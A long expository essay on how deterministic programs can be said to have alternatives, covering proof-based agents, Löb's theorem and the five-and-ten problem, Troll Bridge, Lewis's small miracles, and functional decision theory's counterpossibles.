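Both conditions use the word "can", so Schwarz needs to define it without referring to the list. He suggests that an agent can do something if some available decision would bring it about, where a decision is available if some possible variation in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it.

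To apply this definition to the toy program, we can treat its two inputs as its beliefs about the payoffs. `agent(20, 10)` returns "take 5", so that decision is available, and if the program made it at the actual table, it would get the five. The program can therefore take the five, and the entry is correct. "Fly to the Moon" is incorrect, because nothing would happen if the program returned it. The shortened program, `return "take 10"`, can't take the five, because it ignores its inputs. Schwarz's definition differs here from McCarthy and Hayes's, under which both programs have the same abilities.

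The definition also avoids a counterpossible, because we suppose that the program received a wrong figure for one payoff, which could happen, and not that `agent(5, 10)` returned "take 5". Someone who holds both inputs fixed will still say that the program can't take the five. Schwarz leaves open which variations count as possible, and wonders in a footnote whether a person with a severe fear of spiders could want to touch one. Larry's phobia of red candy raises the same question.

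A label is therefore correct only if two facts outside the list hold: the agent's mechanism can produce the output, and the output leads to the result the planner has recorded. A robot can check the second by trying its commands on different occasions. But the toy program never takes the five when it pays less than the ten, so it never observes what taking the five would lead to. Either its programmer has to supply this information, or the program has to infer it from a description of the world.

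## Can a program prove what would follow from each of its actions?

A program that has a complete description of the world can try to prove what would follow from each of its actions. Vladimir Slepnev described such a program in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). The function `world()` returns a utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is. The agent has its own source code and that of `world()`, but it isn't told which action leads to which utility.

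Slepnev's agent searches through all proofs up to some maximum length, looking for theorems of the form

`agent() == a implies world() == u`

When the search ends, it picks the theorem with the highest *u* and takes the action *a* in that theorem.

Here, "implies" has its meaning from elementary logic. "*P* implies *Q*" is false only if *P* is true and *Q* is false, so it is true whenever *P* is false, whatever *Q* is. This definition gives the theorems an exact meaning, which counterfactuals lack, but it also causes most of the method's problems.

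### One box or two

Slepnev tests the agent on Newcomb's problem. You may take two boxes or only the second. The first contains $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the second if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both.

```
world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
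```

Action 1 is taking only the second box, and action 2 is taking both. The first call to `agent()` is the prediction, and the second is the choice. If `agent()` equals 2, `world()` returns 1,000, and if it equals 1, `world()` returns 1,000,000. The agent proves both statements easily because they follow from the code of `world()` alone, so it takes one box and gets the million.

McCarthy and Hayes's method would give a different answer. If we replace only the second call with a free input, the prediction stays as it was, and taking both boxes pays 1,000 more whatever the second box contains. In a proof, the two calls can't come apart, because they are calls to the same program. (Functional decision theory, a later proposal, also lets the prediction vary with the choice.)

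In *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), Vladimir Nesov uses this example to explain what it means to control a program that has no inputs. `world()` can depend on the agent's action even in places where it doesn't call `agent()`. For example, the predictor could use a different program, `agent2()`, which doesn't resemble `agent()` but always gives the same output. Someone who looked only for calls to `agent()` would miss the prediction, but an agent that can prove that the two programs agree will take it into account. Nesov therefore thinks that a problem should leave the agent to work out how the outcome depends on its action. Emmy could use such proofs to construct the function that Alexei is given.

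### Why the other action doesn't look impossible

Since the agent takes one box, `agent() == 2` is necessarily false. Yet the agent reasons from this assumption without deriving a contradiction.

To see why, suppose the agent proved two different results of taking both boxes, say 1,000 and 2,000. Taking both boxes would then imply a contradiction. Since a contradiction implies everything, the agent could also prove that taking both boxes pays a billion. If its search were long enough to include this proof, it would take both boxes. But then a true assumption would have led to a contradiction, which can't happen if the agent's mathematical theory is consistent. So the agent proves only one result for each action.

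Nesov concludes that the consequences of each action look to the agent like a consistent description of a possible world, although all but one of these worlds are impossible. The agent can't find this out by repeating the last paragraph's argument, because that argument assumes that the agent's theory is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency.

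Slepnev considered this a workable concept of "could" for a deterministic program. He restricted it to the agent's own actions, and expected the method to fail badly if one agent used it to reason about another. The result that the agent proves for the action it takes must be correct, because the assumption that it takes that action is true. For any other action, the argument shows only that the agent proves a single result, not that this result would have happened.

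### A correct proof that leads to the five

Demski and Garrabrant use an agent that chooses between $5 and $10 to show how badly this can go wrong. `world()` returns the amount the agent takes, and *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10.

```
agent():
    search for a proof, for some x and y, that
        agent() == 5 implies world() == x, and
        agent() == 10 implies world() == y
    if there is one with x > y:   return 5
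    otherwise:                    return 10
```

We would expect the search to find no proof with *x* greater than *y*, so that the agent takes the ten. In fact, if the search is long enough, it takes the five. Let *P* be the statement "`agent() == 5` implies `world() == 5`, and `agent() == 10` implies `world() == 0`". The faulty proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose that *P* is provable.
2. Then the agent will find a proof of *P* if it searches for long enough.
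3. According to *P*, the five pays 5 and the ten pays 0, so the agent returns 5.
4. `world()` then returns 5, so the first half of *P* is true.
5. The agent does not return 10, so the "if" part of the second half is false, and the second half is true.
6. Therefore, if *P* is provable, *P* is true.
7. By Löb's theorem, *P* is provable.
8. The agent finds a proof of *P* and takes the five.

The first six steps show only what would be the case if *P* were provable. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, removes that condition. It applies to theories such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can describe programs and proofs by encoding them as numbers. If such a theory can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*. The theory can therefore prove this kind of statement only when it can prove *P* anyway, even though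 the statement just means that a proof of *P* in the theory can be trusted.

Every step of the proof is valid, and *P* is true. It is true that the ten "pays nothing" only because the agent doesn't take it, and the agent doesn't take it because it has proved *P*. More thinking won't help the agent, because its logic contains no mistake.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they gave the five an advantage by making the ten the default. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) examines agents that treat all actions alike, finding one theorem for each and then taking the action with the highest utility. For such an agent, the faulty proof also requires the agent to know that its search would find a proof that taking the ten yields 0 before any proof that taking the ten yields 10. Otherwise the agent can't infer from the existence of a proof that it will act on that proof.

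Slepnev's original agent collects every theorem that has a proof within a length limit. It won't take the five if the ordinary proof that taking the ten yields 10 fits within that limit. But the ordinary proof gets longer as the world program becomes harder to compute, while the faulty proof can skip the computation and hardly grows. So for any limit, we can make the world program complicated enough that the agent may find only the faulty proof.

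### Playing chicken

Nesov suggested a repair that has become known as "playing chicken with the universe": if the agent proves that it will not take an action, it immediately takes it. Slepnev included this rule in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). UDT is updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should do what it would have wanted to commit itself to in advance, and Slepnev was trying to make it precise. His new agent has three steps:

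1. If the theory proves `agent() != a` for some action *a*, return *a*.
2. Otherwise, for each action *a*, find a *u* such that the theory proves "`agent() == a` implies `world() == u`".
3. Return the action with the highest *u*.

If step 2 fails for some action, Slepnev's instruction is to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair".

Suppose the theory proved that the ten pays 0. It also proves that the ten pays 10, directly from the code of `world()`. Together, these theorems imply that the agent doesn't take the ten. But step 1 would then make the agent take the ten, so the theory would have proved something false. This can't happen if the theory is sound (proves only truths). The agent therefore finds only the ordinary theorems and takes the ten. By the same reasoning, it takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

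With a sound theory, the agent never acts on step 1. The rule works like a threat that nobody ever has to carry out.

Changing the order of the search can have the same effect as adding an explicit rule. Suppose that, for each action, an agent tries to prove one utility after another and records the first it can prove. If it starts with 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, it takes the five. This is because a proof that it won't take the ten would make it record those two utilities, and so it wouldn't take the ten. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that it won't take the ten. If it starts with the highest possible utility for each action, this argument fails, because a proof that it won't take the ten would make it record the highest possible utility for the ten. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for agents of this type, starting with the highest utility is the only search order that guarantees the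 best available result whatever the actual payoffs are. Without either this order or the explicit rule, an agent of this type will do badly in some world.

### Actions that the theory leaves open

Playing chicken suggests a new meaning for "the agent can do *A*":

an action *a* is open to an agent if and only if the agent's theory does not prove `agent() != a`.

This is a modal reading in which the possible situations are models of the agent's theory, meaning mathematical structures that satisfy all its axioms. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement the theory can't refute is true in at least one model. We can therefore say that the agent can get *u* if it has an open action *a* such that `world()` returns *u* in every model in which the agent takes *a*. This is the "some choice, all outcomes" form from the logics of ability, with models in place of histories. We hold fixed a definite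 set of statements, the theorems of the agent's theory.

If an agent that plays chicken has a sound theory, every action on its list is open in this sense, even though the agent is deterministic and has its own source code. But which actions are open depends on the theory. To show that Slepnev's agent takes the ten, we assumed that its theory is sound, which the theory itself can't prove. A stronger theory that includes this assumption can refute "the agent takes the five". So the five is open according to the agent's theory but closed according to ours, much as McCarthy's Martians could rule out chess moves that a human spectator had to leave open.

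By this standard, taking the five isn't open to the toy program from the beginning, because Peano arithmetic can prove from the program's single comparison that `agent(5, 10)` doesn't return "take 5". The toy program therefore has no more options than the shortened program, `return "take 10"`. It seems wrong that a program should lose an option by being simple enough to understand. We could restore the option by counting only very short proofs, but then the program's abilities would depend on an arbitrary limit.

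In the models where an agent that plays chicken takes the five, the ordinary theorems about the payoffs are still provable and would lead it to take the ten, so it can only have taken the five because of step 1. These models must therefore contain something that counts as a proof that the agent won't take the five. (Besides the ordinary numbers, they contain infinitely large ones, which can encode "proofs" that nobody could write down.) So the agent takes the five only where its own mathematics "proves" something false, which is very different from what we mean when we say that someone could have taken the other banknote.

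Playing chicken also has practical drawbacks. Slepnev's agent needs an oracle that can determine whether any given statement is provable, and no ordinary program can do this. The rule can also require the agent to act badly. If a robot at the edge of a cliff proves that it won't jump, it has to jump. Its designers' confidence that this will never happen depends on the theory being sound and the proof checker having no bugs. Benson-Tilsen objects that the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and that it is unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code.

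### The troll under the bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a problem in which playing chicken leads to another bad proof. As *Troll Bridge* tells the story, an agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as faulty logic. In the mathematical version, the payoffs are:

| Action | Peano arithmetic is consistent | Peano arithmetic is inconsistent |
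|---|---|---|
| Cross | 10 | −10 |
| Don't cross | 0 | 0 |

The agent uses Peano arithmetic, takes the action for which it can prove the highest utility, and stays where it is when in doubt. It also avoids the faulty proof in the five-and-ten problem.

Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields a utility of −10, but crosses anyway. It must also have proved that crossing yields 10 or 0, or it would not have crossed. Since crossing can't have two different utilities, the theory proves that the agent doesn't cross. But the agent does cross, and we can prove this in the theory by retracing the agent's search. The theory is therefore inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.

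So if it is provable that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that crossing yields −10. The agent therefore does not cross, and gets 0. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, a program consisting only of `return "cross"` would get 10.

Staying put is understandable for an agent that acts only on proofs and can't prove that its theory is consistent. But its reason for staying put is worrying. It should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, yet it is certain that the bridge would blow up, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

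A commenter defends the agent by arguing that crossing really would be a sign of inconsistency. The agent would cross only if it had proved that crossing was a good idea. That would amount to proving its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do. The reply is that we shouldn't assess actions this way. A chess player considering an unusual move has to work out where it leads. If she instead reasons that she would have to be crazy to play it, and that a crazy player would go on to lose, she may reject a good move only because she wasn't going to play it.

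This reply seems right, and it suggests that the repair fixes less than it appeared to. When the payoffs depend only on what the agent does, it doesn't matter that the agent takes its other actions only in models where its mathematics has gone wrong. The troll makes the payoff also depend on whether the mathematics has gone wrong, so the agent blames the action for a disaster that comes from the strange circumstances in which it would have taken it. But without some form of playing chicken, the faulty proofs about the five and the ten come back, and *Troll Bridge* points out that these are much more common than trolls.

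### Judging other programs

Soares and Fallenstein (2015) give a mixed assessment of the proof-based approach in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. They like that nobody has to tell the agent where it is in the world, because it can find its copies and predictors through the proofs. They accept the oracle because they want to define the best choice rather than write a practical program.

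They worry more about cases where nothing useful can be proved. The world may be random, or it may contain other agents that are searching for proofs about what this one will do. The theory may then be too weak to prove a definite outcome for any action.

Their other objection concerns judgments about other programs. Suppose an agent has the actions High, Med and Low, which yield utilities of 3, 2 and 1, and its code always returns Low. We use the proof-based procedure to find this agent's best action. The procedure goes through the outcomes from best to worst and recommends the first action that it can prove leads to the outcome. Since the agent provably doesn't choose Med, the procedure can prove "if the agent chooses Med, the utility is 3". If it considers Med before High, it recommends Med instead of High.

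The procedure avoids this mistake when it judges itself, because starting with the best outcome is a disguised form of playing chicken. But ability statements are usually about another agent. When a programmer says that a faulty program could have got 3 by choosing High, she is judging a program whose output she can prove. The proof-based approach gives the wrong answer here, as Slepnev expected. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that logical implication is the right way to express such judgments, and leave open whether any satisfactory general method exists.

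### Probabilities in place of proofs

If certainty causes the trouble, an agent could assign probabilities to mathematical claims, including claims about its own output, and take the action with the highest expected utility. It could then cross the bridge if it thought the risk was small.

For an action with probability 0, however, the agent would get 0/0, as Emmy did. We can again make the agent play chicken by having it take any action it assigns probability 0. But Benson-Tilsen warns that in one well-known framework for probabilities over mathematical claims, this may only make the action's probability infinitely small.

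Even if all the probabilities are defined, they may be unreasonable. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path. It thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, which would also make it insane and lead to bad results. An agent that goes left for this reason has learned nothing about the right-hand path.

An agent can also choose badly when it assigns high probabilities only to true statements. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 proposal gives the example of a world where the payoff is 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for any other action. If the agent is 99 percent sure that action 1 implies a payoff of 1 and that action 2 implies a payoff of 5, it takes action 2. Both statements are then true, the first because the agent didn't take action 1, but the agent gets 995 less than it would have gotten from action 1.

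One remedy is to make the agent occasionally try each action at random, so that its estimates reflect experience. Demski and Garrabrant object that an action taken unpredictably may have different consequences from the same action taken routinely. In their example, an applicant for a job as a security guard faces an interviewer who can read its source code. The interviewer might overlook a rare random theft, but wouldn't hire an applicant that would steal on purpose. Random trials could therefore lead the applicant to conclude that stealing is profitable.

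In the probabilistic version of *Troll Bridge*, the agent assigns probability 0 to anything its theory refutes, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent's reason for crossing is that it gave crossing probability 0. A similar argument from Löb's theorem shows that the agent is certain the bridge would blow up if it crossed. It therefore doesn't cross, even if an explosion would be only 0.000001 worse than staying put and a safe crossing would be 10 better. If the agent sometimes crosses at random, the troll can blow up the bridge in those cases too.

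The agent in this version knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real reasoner does. *Troll Bridge* extends the result to an agent based on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims and improving them with more computation. This agent might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it comes across the argument and stops. The proof of this case is missing, so it is less secure than the others.

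More recently, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, have used probabilities to study when an agent would have no reason to modify itself. Their agent considers each action *a* that is available on an observation *o*, and takes the one with the highest value of

E(*u* | my policy gives *a* on *o*),

the expected utility on the supposition that it responds to *o* with *a*. The supposition is a sentence in the agent's own language. As long as the agent doesn't already know its policy, the sentence is neither a contradiction nor a certainty for it, even if its code rules out *a*.

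Demski and colleagues note that Löb's theorem is an obstacle for agents that need to *prove* that their later selves will act well, and they repeat Stuart Armstrong's observation that this obstacle doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. A probabilistic agent that respects proofs can still be misled by a proof about itself, though, as happens in the troll problem. Demski and colleagues also sketch a result in which an agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself. The result assumes that the world is fair, meaning that utility depends on what the agent does and not on how it thinks. This assumption excludes the troll, who punishes agents for their reasons.

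On the corresponding modal reading, an action is open if the agent gives it a probability above 0. This no longer requires an oracle, and it allows agents to be unsure of their own mathematics. But the toy program's five is open only to a reasoner that hasn't yet worked through the comparison. The value such a reasoner assigns to the five depends on how it spreads its probabilities over situations that can't occur.

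## If a program had acted otherwise, what else would have been different?

The toy program's code, its two payoffs and the physical laws governing its computer together imply that it takes the ten. If it had taken the five, something else would therefore have been different. The computer might have executed the code wrongly, it might have been running other code, or the function `agent` might have had a different value for the inputs 5 and 10, which is impossible. There may be no fact about which of these would have been the case. This hardly seems to matter for a program alone at a table, since the five is presumably worth 5 in every case. It matters when the world also contains a copy of the program or a device that predicts what the program does.

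### A small miracle

Philosophers first asked this question about people. According to David Lewis, if someone in a deterministic world had acted otherwise, the past would have been the same until shortly before the act. Then a "small miracle" would have occurred, meaning a small local violation of the laws of nature, such as a few extra nerve cells firing. After that, the laws would have held again.

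This sounds as if people could work miracles. Uzquiano, in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?*, quotes the taunt that Lewis gave to an imaginary opponent: if he can break the laws of nature with so little effort, can he also bend spoons? Lewis replied in 1981 by separating two claims:

- Weak: I am able to do something such that, if I did it, some law would have failed to hold.
- Strong: I am able to break a law, either by my act itself or by something that my act causes.

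Lewis accepted only the weak claim. If he had raised his hand, the miracle would have come before the hand went up, so raising it would neither have violated a law nor caused a violation. He therefore had to reject the principle, spelled out in Pruss (2010), *Lewis on what we can do*, that if I can do *A*, and *B* would be the case if I did *A*, then I can make *B* happen. The principle is too broad as it stands, because Ann can whistle, and two and two would make four if she whistled, but she can't make two and two make four. Lewis's critics could restrict it to cases where *B* is otherwise false, which are the cases that matter here.

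The weak claim contains the word "able", so it doesn't explain what the ability to act otherwise is. When Lewis died in 2001, he left an outline of an explanation, which Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle discuss in *Nihil Obstat*. On this account, someone is able to do something if and only if there is no obstacle to doing it, where an obstacle is a "robust preventer". Glue under the banknote would presumably be an obstacle to taking the five, but it is much harder to say whether the program's own comparison is one.

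A small miracle, like the cut in a system of automata, leaves the past unchanged, changes one thing, and lets the usual rules determine what follows. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) treats Pearl's interventions as models of what Lewis called the closest possible world. In its example, a genetic lesion makes people more likely to smoke and to get cancer. If we suppose that someone without the lesion smokes, that person still lacks the lesion, because intervening on smoking does not change its causes.

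For the toy program, the miracle would be a hardware fault that makes the computer print "take 5", although `agent(5, 10)` still equals "take 10". This is not a counterpossible, because computers can malfunction without any change to arithmetic.

### Betting on a miracle

Even a small miracle causes trouble when money depends on it. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, begins with two people on a roof. One says, "If you jumped, you would die." The other answers, "If I jumped, there would be a safety net," because he would never jump without one. Both seem right, but they hold different things fixed. Gallow is interested in the kind of counterfactual that holds fixed whatever the supposed act doesn't influence, such as the missing net. For this kind, each of the following claims is plausible in a deterministic world:

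- If you had chosen otherwise, every law of nature would still have held.
- If you had chosen otherwise, the universe would still have begun in the same state.
- If you had chosen otherwise, something that is actually true would have been false.
- If one thing would have been the case, and another thing would have been the case, then whatever follows from the two together would also have been the case.

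They can't all be true. The laws and the initial state together imply everything that actually happens. So if both would have been the same had you chosen otherwise, the combination principle implies that everything would have been the same, including your choice.

Lewis gives up the claim about the laws. The philosopher Cian Dorr gives up the claim about the initial state, so on his view, if someone had chosen differently today, the universe would have begun differently. Denying that anything would have been different would be worse, because then nothing would depend on anyone's choices.

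Now suppose you are certain that the laws are deterministic and never fail, and someone offers you two bets:

| | Every law always holds | Some law fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $10 | $0 |
| Bet B | $1 | $11 |

You should obviously take bet A. But if you agree with Lewis and follow causal decision theory, which recommends the act that would have the best results, B looks better whichever bet you are going to take. If you are going to take A, you expect $10, but you think that if you had taken B, a law would have failed and B would have paid $11. If you are going to take B, you expect $1, but you think A would have paid nothing. Someone who agrees with Dorr makes the same mistake with bets about the initial state of the universe.

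Some philosophers reply that these are not genuine decisions, or that they are too far-fetched for our judgments about them to be worth much. But a similar bet is quite ordinary for a program, with "the processor makes an error during this run" in place of "some law fails". A program that models every alternative to its actual choice as the result of a processor error will overvalue bets on such errors, however reliable its processor is.

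Gallow's own solution is to give up the combination principle. On this view, if you had chosen otherwise, the laws would have held, and the initial state would have been the same, but it doesn't follow that both would have been true together. Causal decision theory then recommends bet A. But no single possible world contains everything that would have been the case, which fits poorly with a program that evaluates each action by simulating one complete world in which it takes that action.

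### Changing one output out of two

A supposition that changes only one output runs into a different problem when another machine runs the same code. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that plays a game once against an exact copy of itself. Each can cooperate or defect, and they can't communicate. The program's payoffs are:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Program cooperates | 2 | 0 |
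| Program defects | 3 | 1 |

A hardware fault in one machine has no effect on the other. So if the program evaluates its options by supposing that only its own output changes, it assigns the same probability *p* to the copy's cooperating whichever option it considers. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2*p*, and defecting has an expected payoff of 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1, which is higher by 1 whatever *p* is. The copy does the same calculation, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have cooperated and got 2 each.

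The calculation includes two outcomes, 3 and 0, that can't occur if both machines work, because identical programs in identical situations give identical outputs. The problem also arises without a perfect copy. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an agent playing against its programmers, who know its code well enough to predict its move with 90 percent accuracy.

Many decision theorists still think defecting is right, because nothing the program does in its own room can affect what the copy does. Schwarz, one of these theorists, suggests in *On Functional Decision Theory* that we could instead get agents to cooperate by building them to care about each other. With the payoffs above, a program that valued the copy's score as much as its own would do better by cooperating, whatever the copy did.

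*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a case that is harder to defend. Death, who predicts people perfectly, tells a man in Damascus that he will come for him tomorrow. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo, and Death will be in whichever city the man chooses. For one dollar, the man can buy a truly random coin that would give him an even chance of escaping. He values his life at a million dollars, so he should buy it. But if he supposes that his own movements change while Death's plans stay fixed, at least one city will seem to offer an even chance of survival for free. He therefore refuses the coin, although he fully believes that Death will find him without it.

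### A function with another value

In Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. The copy computes the same function, so the agent supposes that the copy's output changes along with its own. Cooperating is then worth 2 and defecting is worth 1. If the opponent matches the agent's move only 80 percent of the time and otherwise makes the opposite move, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2, or 1.6, while defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3, or 1.4.

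Supposing that a program had acted otherwise works much like one of Pearl's interventions. A causal decision theorist changes the variable for the agent's physical act and works out the effects. A functional decision theorist changes a variable for the output of the agent's function, and a graph shows which parts of the world depend on it. To show what counts as dependence, Yudkowsky and Soares describe two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Both display 7336, even if their designs differ, because they are computing the same sum. If both happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and one would still be pink if the other were green. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) compares decision theories by how far the hypothetical world used to evaluate an act differs from the actual one. By this measure, functional decision theory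 makes larger changes than causal decision theory but smaller ones than evidential decision theory, which favors the act that would be the best news.

Supposing that a fixed function has another value is a counterpossible, like supposing that 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such suppositions the main drawback of their theory. Ideally, they would like an operation that takes any mathematical statement, true or false, and gives the probabilities of everything else if that statement were true. They don't know how to define one, so they assume that someone supplies the graph. Pearl explained how to discover causal connections from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for connections between mathematical facts.

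Soares and Fallenstein describe some of what is missing. An agent would have to recognize its own algorithm even when it is written in another programming language or deliberately disguised. It would also need to know which laws of logic fail if the algorithm returns something other than what it actually returns, and how this failure affects other algorithms. Soares and Fallenstein aren't sure that these questions have answers.

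Yudkowsky and Soares are more hopeful, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. But the conjecture is still an open question, unlike the toy program's output. Soares and Fallenstein have a better example, which supposes that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. We can describe how internet encryption would then break down, and the description would still seem right after someone had proved that some of these problems are slow to solve.

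Schwarz has more specific worries. Mathematicians usually suppose something impossible in order to refute it. For example, they suppose that there is a largest prime, derive a contradiction, and conclude that there isn't one. If an agent reasoned this way from "my function returns 'cooperate'", it could derive any conclusion, including that the copy hands over a round square.

Schwarz also doubts that the agent would still have coherent probabilities. Presumably it remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic while it supposes that its function has another value. But those axioms imply that the function doesn't have that value. The agent is then certain of the axioms and also of something that contradicts them, which the rules of probability forbid.

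Schwarz's remaining worry is how far the change extends. Suppose a man is deciding whether to have children, which he is sure would make him miserable. His father faced the same decision and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably never have been born, and he is glad to exist. So the theory recommends that he have children and be miserable. Schwarz also asks what happens to the function's outputs for other inputs. If they may change too, an agent might choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different situation.

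### Impossible suppositions in computability theory

In Stalnaker's theory of conditionals, every counterpossible is trivially true, so none of them could guide a choice. *Counterpossibles in Science* (Jenny 2018) argues that they can't all be trivially true, because an established branch of mathematics depends on telling true counterpossibles from false ones.

His examples come from the theory of what algorithms can decide. The validity problem is to decide, for any sentence of standard predicate logic, whether it is logically valid. The halting problem is to decide whether a computer will eventually stop on a given input. Arithmetical truth is the problem of deciding which sentences of arithmetic are true. No algorithm solves any of the three. Since algorithms are abstract objects that don't depend on technology or the laws of physics, Jenny takes this to be a necessary fact. But compare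 two statements:

- If an algorithm could decide the validity problem, an algorithm could decide the halting problem.
- If an algorithm could decide the validity problem, an algorithm could decide arithmetical truth.

Computability theorists accept the first statement and reject the second. They justify this by imagining an ordinary computer connected to an "oracle", a device that correctly answers any question about validity. A program on this computer could use the oracle's answers to solve the halting problem, but no program could use them to decide arithmetical truth.

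Timothy Williamson holds that all counterpossibles are true and that our contrary intuitions are mistaken. Jenny replies that philosophers should not lightly conclude that a mathematical discipline has nothing to study. One might answer that the theorems about oracles contain no impossible suppositions, so mathematicians could do without the conditionals. Jenny argues that this would change the subject, because the theorems are interesting because they show which problems could be decided if others could be.

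Jenny's case is good evidence that some counterpossibles are informative, but it helps less with finding the ones that functional decision theory needs. With the oracle, we know exactly what to change, because we add one device and keep the rest of the computer. We could similarly replace every call to `agent()` in a world program with a device that always answers "cooperate", but this would miss a copy of the agent written in another language, which was the problem that Soares and Fallenstein raised.

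Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, answers the worry about probabilities by distinguishing what the agent means by a word from what the theorist means by it. Suppose an agent considers what would be the case if some statement were both true and not true. A theorist can describe the agent as temporarily using "not" in a nonstandard sense. The theorist's own "not" keeps its usual meaning, and the probabilities the theorist ascribes to the agent still obey the usual rules. To evaluate a counterpossible, the agent looks for a reinterpretation of its words that makes the "if" part true and checks whether it also makes the "then" part true. Kocurek admits that this is not a complete theory, because vastly many reinterpretations are possible and only the context determines which are reasonable. For the program and its copy, we would still need a reason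 to prefer a reinterpretation on which both cooperate.

### Other code in the same machine

We can avoid impossible suppositions by letting the code vary. For example, a robot might read its own source code, *A*, and then go left. Later it runs *A* on a simulator with the same observations and finds that *A* goes left. To say that the robot could have gone right while holding *A* fixed, we have to suppose that *A* returns something it doesn't return. If we let the code vary, we can suppose instead that, had the robot gone right, its code would have been something else, say *B*, and it would have read *B* instead of *A*. This proposal is called policy-dependent source code, because what the robot finds when it reads its code depends on its whole policy, including what it does afterward.

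The proposal is more like the remark about the safety net than the warning about the fall, because we infer from the supposed act what must have been true beforehand. If the robot had contained *B*, its programmers would have written *B*, and something would have led them to do so. We can trace this back to a different initial state of the universe, different laws or a different chance event. In a deterministic world, we therefore face the choice between Lewis and Dorr again, now about the programmers.

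Schwarz wonders why functional decision theory doesn't take a similar route. He suggests that the agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who cooperates here", which could easily be true, as there are possible agents of that kind. Kocurek explains the difference by means of two readings of "if the agent's function had a different output":

- This function: the function that the agent actually runs would have had a different output. This is a counterpossible.
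- Whichever function the agent runs: the agent would have run some function with a different output. This is an ordinary counterfactual.

He thinks the ordinary counterfactual is enough to get the recommendations Yudkowsky and Soares want, such as taking only one box in Newcomb's problem. It also suits most people better, since they don't know which function describes their own decisions.

The two readings give different results unless the agent satisfies a principle that Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness. Let *d* be the function that the agent actually runs. The agent satisfies the principle if it remains certain that it runs *d* both when it supposes that *d* has a different output and when it supposes that its function, whichever that is, has a different output. Given the principle and a few further assumptions, the two readings give the same results, and the counterpossible is unavoidable.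 Kocurek thinks that people rarely satisfy the principle, though someone might after years of therapy or a series of invasive brain scans. He considers the principle more reasonable for artificial agents that can read their own source code.

However, Counterfactual Robustness concerns what an agent holds fixed in a supposition, and an agent that can read its own code doesn't have to hold that code fixed. Someone who is certain that she took the train this morning doesn't hold this fixed when she considers what would have happened if she had taken the bus. In the same way, an agent can be certain that its code is *A* and still suppose that it would have had other code if it had acted otherwise.

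Yudkowsky and Soares considered and rejected a version of their theory in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different function. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has predicted the output of *d*, and this prediction stays the same if the agent merely imagines using another function. For the prediction to change, the agent must imagine that everyone who predicts *d* does so as if *d* behaved differently, which reintroduces the counterpossible. This objection is convincing if the predictor worked out *d* independently of the agent. But if the predictor simply read the code on the agent's machine, different code there would have led to a different prediction, and no impossible supposition is needed.

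### Would it still be the same agent?

A program with different code may seem to be a different program. On that view, if the changed program takes the five, then some program can take the five, but the toy program can't.

One answer is that we don't usually identify an agent with its exact code. Programmers say that a program has a bug and that the next version of the same program won't. If the agent is the robot and not the text in its memory, it survives a change of code as a person survives a change of mind. Kocurek's ordinary counterfactual requires something like this, because it concerns the same agent running a different function. Another answer is that holding the code fixed makes the alternative stranger. If a program that always takes the larger amount were to take the five, we would more naturally conclude that it didn't always take the larger amount than that its rule required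 taking the five.

The answers help, but they make "the program can take the five" very easy to satisfy, because any computer connected to the gripper would take the five if it ran suitable code. To say something about this particular program, we would have to limit how much of its code may change. The toy program needs only a reversed comparison to take the five, while a large program might need thousands of changes.

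When we suppose that a program had acted otherwise, we must also limit what else changes. Yudkowsky and Soares describe someone who can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learn that she took the $1, we may infer that she had a good reason, perhaps that a stranger nearby is paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she actually took the $100, taking the $1 instead would have left her poorer. An agent may confuse these two cases if it evaluates taking the five by imagining the most likely way it could have had code that takes the five. Programmers are more likely to write such code where fives are valuable, so the agent could overestimate the five, even after taking the ten many times and always getting 10.

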